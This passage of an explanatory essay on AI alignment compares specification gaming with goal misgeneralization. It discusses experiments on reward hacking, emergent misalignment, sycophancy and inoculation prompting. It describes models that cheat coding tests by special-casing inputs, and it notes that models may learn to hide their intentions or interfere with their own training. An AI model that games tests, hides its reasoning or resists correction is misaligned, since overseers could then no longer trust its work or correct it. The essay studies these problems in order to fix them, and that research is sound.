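The main practical reason to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization is that they seem to need different fixes. If the feedback was wrong, developers should correct it. If it was right but underspecified, they should widen the range of training situations or change the learning method's inductive biases. This advice works in the standard cases. The boat race needed a reward that gave no points for circling, while CoinRun needed some training levels with the coin in other places and could keep the same reward.

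The advice depends on using the generalization-based rule. Under the objective-based rule, Ben would start by rewriting his reward function, but Rohin Shah points out that correcting a reward for situations that never occur in training doesn't change the trained system. Ben first needs training mazes with grey doors and red lamps, and whether his function is correct matters only after he has them.

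### How much would the rewards have to change?

Many failures involve both wrong feedback and bad generalization, so developers need to know which contributed more. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure came mainly from the rewards if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and mainly from the inductive biases if even large changes would have made little difference.

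Suppose two companies each train a coding assistant on programmers' verdicts. At each company, the programmers wrongly approved 40 programs that cheat by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Both assistants now cheat on 31 percent of new tasks (a log-odds of −0.8). Correcting one wrong verdict and retraining lowers the log-odds by 0.08 at the first company, but by only 0.005 at the second, where the assistant has a strong bias towards cheating.

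| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 40 | 40 |
| Cheating before any correction | 31% | 31% |
| Cheating after correcting all 40 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Changes needed to reach 1.8% | 40 | 640 |

The first company can solve its problem by correcting the verdicts. The second would also have to change 600 correct verdicts, giving wrong feedback to counteract a bias. The second company would do better to look for the source of the bias, perhaps in earlier training, or to add tasks on which cheating clearly fails.

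For Ana's maze agent, no number of changed rewards is likely to be enough, because only different mazes can separate exits from red things.

The most direct way to estimate these numbers is a retraining experiment like the one suggested for sycophancy, repeated with several random seeds. This is expensive for a large model. *Data attribution* tries to estimate each training example's effect without retraining. A simple version uses the fact that a training step on example z moves the network's parameters a small distance η in the direction that reduces the loss ℓ(z). If s is the log-odds of the bad behaviour, the step changes it by approximately

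change in s ≈ −η · (∇s · ∇ℓ(z))

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters. Adding this up over every step that used z gives an estimate of the example's contribution. Developers can then check the examples with the largest contributions for mistakes.

The estimate is less reliable in reinforcement learning because the policy produces its own training data. If the boat had earned nothing for its first few circles, its later attempts would have been different, and a calculation based on the recorded attempts would not account for this.

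Misalignment also doesn't always increase in proportion to the share of bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it general questions under a system prompt that required answers in the form of a Python string. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, 22.3 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 25.0 percent when the mixture was 90 percent insecure code.

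A developer who reduced the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent would therefore see little improvement. Attribution methods that test one example at a time might show that no example mattered much, although together the examples caused the problem. The result also depends on the test. Without the Python prompt, less than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned at every share of insecure code up to 90 percent, which would have left almost nothing to attribute. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. These models learned from examples rather than rewards, but Ngo's measure could have the same problems with rewards.

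### A model that cheats despite perfect labels

In one experiment, correct labels made the behaviour worse. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program had to include a special exception for the wrong one, which the team counted as a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

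1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions. It hacked in 28 percent of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones with the help of an AI judge, and filtered out any remaining hacks. A manual check found two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
3. They removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model to imitate these answers, including the written reasoning.

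The retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the team left the instruction in the training prompts, the model hacked less often than before.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the honest answers. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one answer, the model considered building a workaround for the wrong tests and then wrote a correct program. By removing the instruction, the team taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

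Another possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait, mainly to other copies of the same model, through data that seems unrelated to the trait. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot, did so less often. But all of them hacked more than they did after training with the instruction left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

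Both results would make sense if the honest programs make hacking less likely, the reasoning about tests makes it more likely, and the reasoning has a bigger effect on a model that didn't already think much about tests. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this explanation, and Azarbal agreed with readers that the experiment would be valuable.

Alex Turner, who suggested the project, sees the result as support for his view that rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them. One commenter replied that the experiment tests the weaker claim that training on written reasoning makes a model write similar reasoning. The network may learn to produce that text through different internal computations from the ones that first produced it.

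If we judge only the programs, the feedback was correct, so this failure counts as goal misgeneralization under the generalization-based rule. The usual remedy is to widen the training situations, but the training and test problems came from the same collection, and the team says the training data was not underspecified relative to the test. Leaving the instruction in worked better.

If good feedback must also depend on the model's reasons, some of the feedback was wrong, and the remedy under this label is to reject honest programs when the model's reasoning is suspicious. This remedy is more promising but risky, because penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions. Azarbal calls such penalties "the forbidden technique".

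The result comes from one coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it, and the team used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. They say the effect they found is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The result is good evidence that correct labels aren't always enough, but it doesn't show that this problem is common.

### Inoculation prompting

Azarbal and colleagues call their method *re-contextualization* because the model produces an answer under one prompt and trains on it under another. They removed a request for bad behaviour. In *inoculation prompting*, developers instead add such a request to the training prompt, then remove it before people use the model. The rewards or example answers stay the same.

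In an example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025), all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when later prompts omit that sentence.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four tasks. The example answers were bad in two tasks and correct but one-sided in the other two.

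| Task | Problem with the training data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Bad: programs passed only the visible test | Write code that works only on this test | More correct programs, fewer hacks |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Bad: replies were toxic | Write a mean reply | Less harassment |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | One-sided: reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive | Reviews that mention ambiance score higher | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
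| Checking maths answers | One-sided: users were always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong users |

The same remedy therefore helped with both kinds of failure. In the coding task, with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training example was a hack.

The method was also sensitive to wording. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The method also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent.

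In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work, a member of the project argued that inoculation works because the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't push it to cheat more. If this is right, instructions that produce more bad behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had no instruction tuning and probably ignored the instructions, none of which made it hack before training. Inoculation still reduced its hacking, so the explanation seems incomplete. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that such prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

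Wichers and colleagues used only imitation. They mention that Azarbal and others applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also tried it with two small models whose training environment had a loophole. The prompt told the models about the loophole, and they exploited it almost 100 percent of the time in training. Once the researchers removed that text, the models hardly ever did. The reward had been wrong throughout, but a change of prompt was enough to stop the hacking. (Models that hack nearly every training problem get little practice at solving them, though, so developers who want that skill still need a better reward.)

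Other ways of changing a model before or during training have worked less well against wrong rewards. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks raised an open model's hack rate on one coding benchmark from 3 to 38 percent. Models that had first been through character training, which teaches a set of written values, still learned to hack on coding tasks. Using about a quarter of each training step for questions about those values did not reduce the hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

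### Does inoculation remove the behaviour?

Some of the apparent benefit may come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes new experiments on seven setups from the two original papers. Irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes suppressed the unwanted behaviour too. The inoculation prompts often suppressed behaviour that developers would want to keep. Using thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted behaviour, but often restored the unwanted behaviour too.

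These experiments used one random seed per result, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of the benefit comes from the change of prompt. The change probably doesn't explain all of it. In the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that inoculation had a benefit beyond that of placebo prompts. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models.

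The behaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked their name in the answer format from training, these models replied "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never gave this reply. But with the instruction back in the prompt, they gave it nearly 100 percent of the time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered it.

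Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the problem in some models. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the exact instruction made 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's replies to other questions misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's.

Developers can search for such triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the network in an internal state similar to the one the training prompt produces. This similarity predicts the effect better than similar wording does. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers by adding clean examples with neutral, unrelated and opposite prompts. This widens the range of training situations, as one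 would to fix misgeneralization, even when the original problem was bad examples.

Inoculation also can't supply information that the training data lacks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied a rebuilt version of the maths task. With the instruction placed after the user's message, agreement with wrong answers fell by 20.9 percentage points on average. But the models actually corrected the user in less than 0.6 percent of cases under every condition. They refused, gave no usable answer, or kept the user's mistake while appearing to disagree. A model trained only on conversations in which the user is right may need examples of correcting someone.

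### Two categories, a scale or a list of questions?

The argument for keeping two categories is that wrong feedback and missing situations need different fixes. Ana's rewards were already right, so better judges won't help her. If a company's programmers keep approving cheats, giving the model more of the same tasks won't help. The sycophancy result supports this view, since suppressing agreement didn't teach the models to correct anyone.

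However, the perfect-labels experiment doesn't fit this scheme well, and inoculation helped with both kinds of data. The two companies in the example have the same number of wrong verdicts but need different remedies. The category therefore gives developers a reasonable first guess about what to fix, but they still have to test it.

Ngo's measure works better for the two companies because it treats the categories as ends of a scale. He also applies it to systems that keep learning while people use them. Their goals might take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training steps to change, and he sees no need to draw a line between these cases. If developers want one, he suggests following Paul Christiano and asking whether better feedback could change the system's goals before the system causes a catastrophe. That depends on how fast the system does damage as well as how fast it learns. Developers have time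 to correct a chatbot that flatters people, but they may not have time to correct a system that could disable its own oversight in a few steps.

One objection is that developers can't tell from a single number *which* situations to add. The number can also change with the test prompt, as it would have for the models trained on insecure code. A commenter on Ngo's essay also objected that a highly capable system might interfere with its own training to avoid being changed, which would make the number of steps it would otherwise need irrelevant.

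Shah's alternative is to ask directly about the feedback, the training data and what the model knows that its overseers don't. This works well for the perfect-labels experiment. The feedback on the programs was right, the training problems covered the test problems, and the judge scored only the programs, not the reasoning behind them. These answers direct attention to the reasoning, whether the failure was gaming or misgeneralization.

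The first two questions are largely the old categories under new names, but a team can answer "bad" to both, or to neither, and doesn't have to choose one label for the whole failure. A more serious weakness is that the questions don't show how much each problem contributes. The second company would correctly answer that its feedback contained 40 mistakes, and could spend months fixing them to reduce cheating from 31 to 27 percent. It also needs something like Ngo's measure, ideally from a small retraining run before it pays for new labels.
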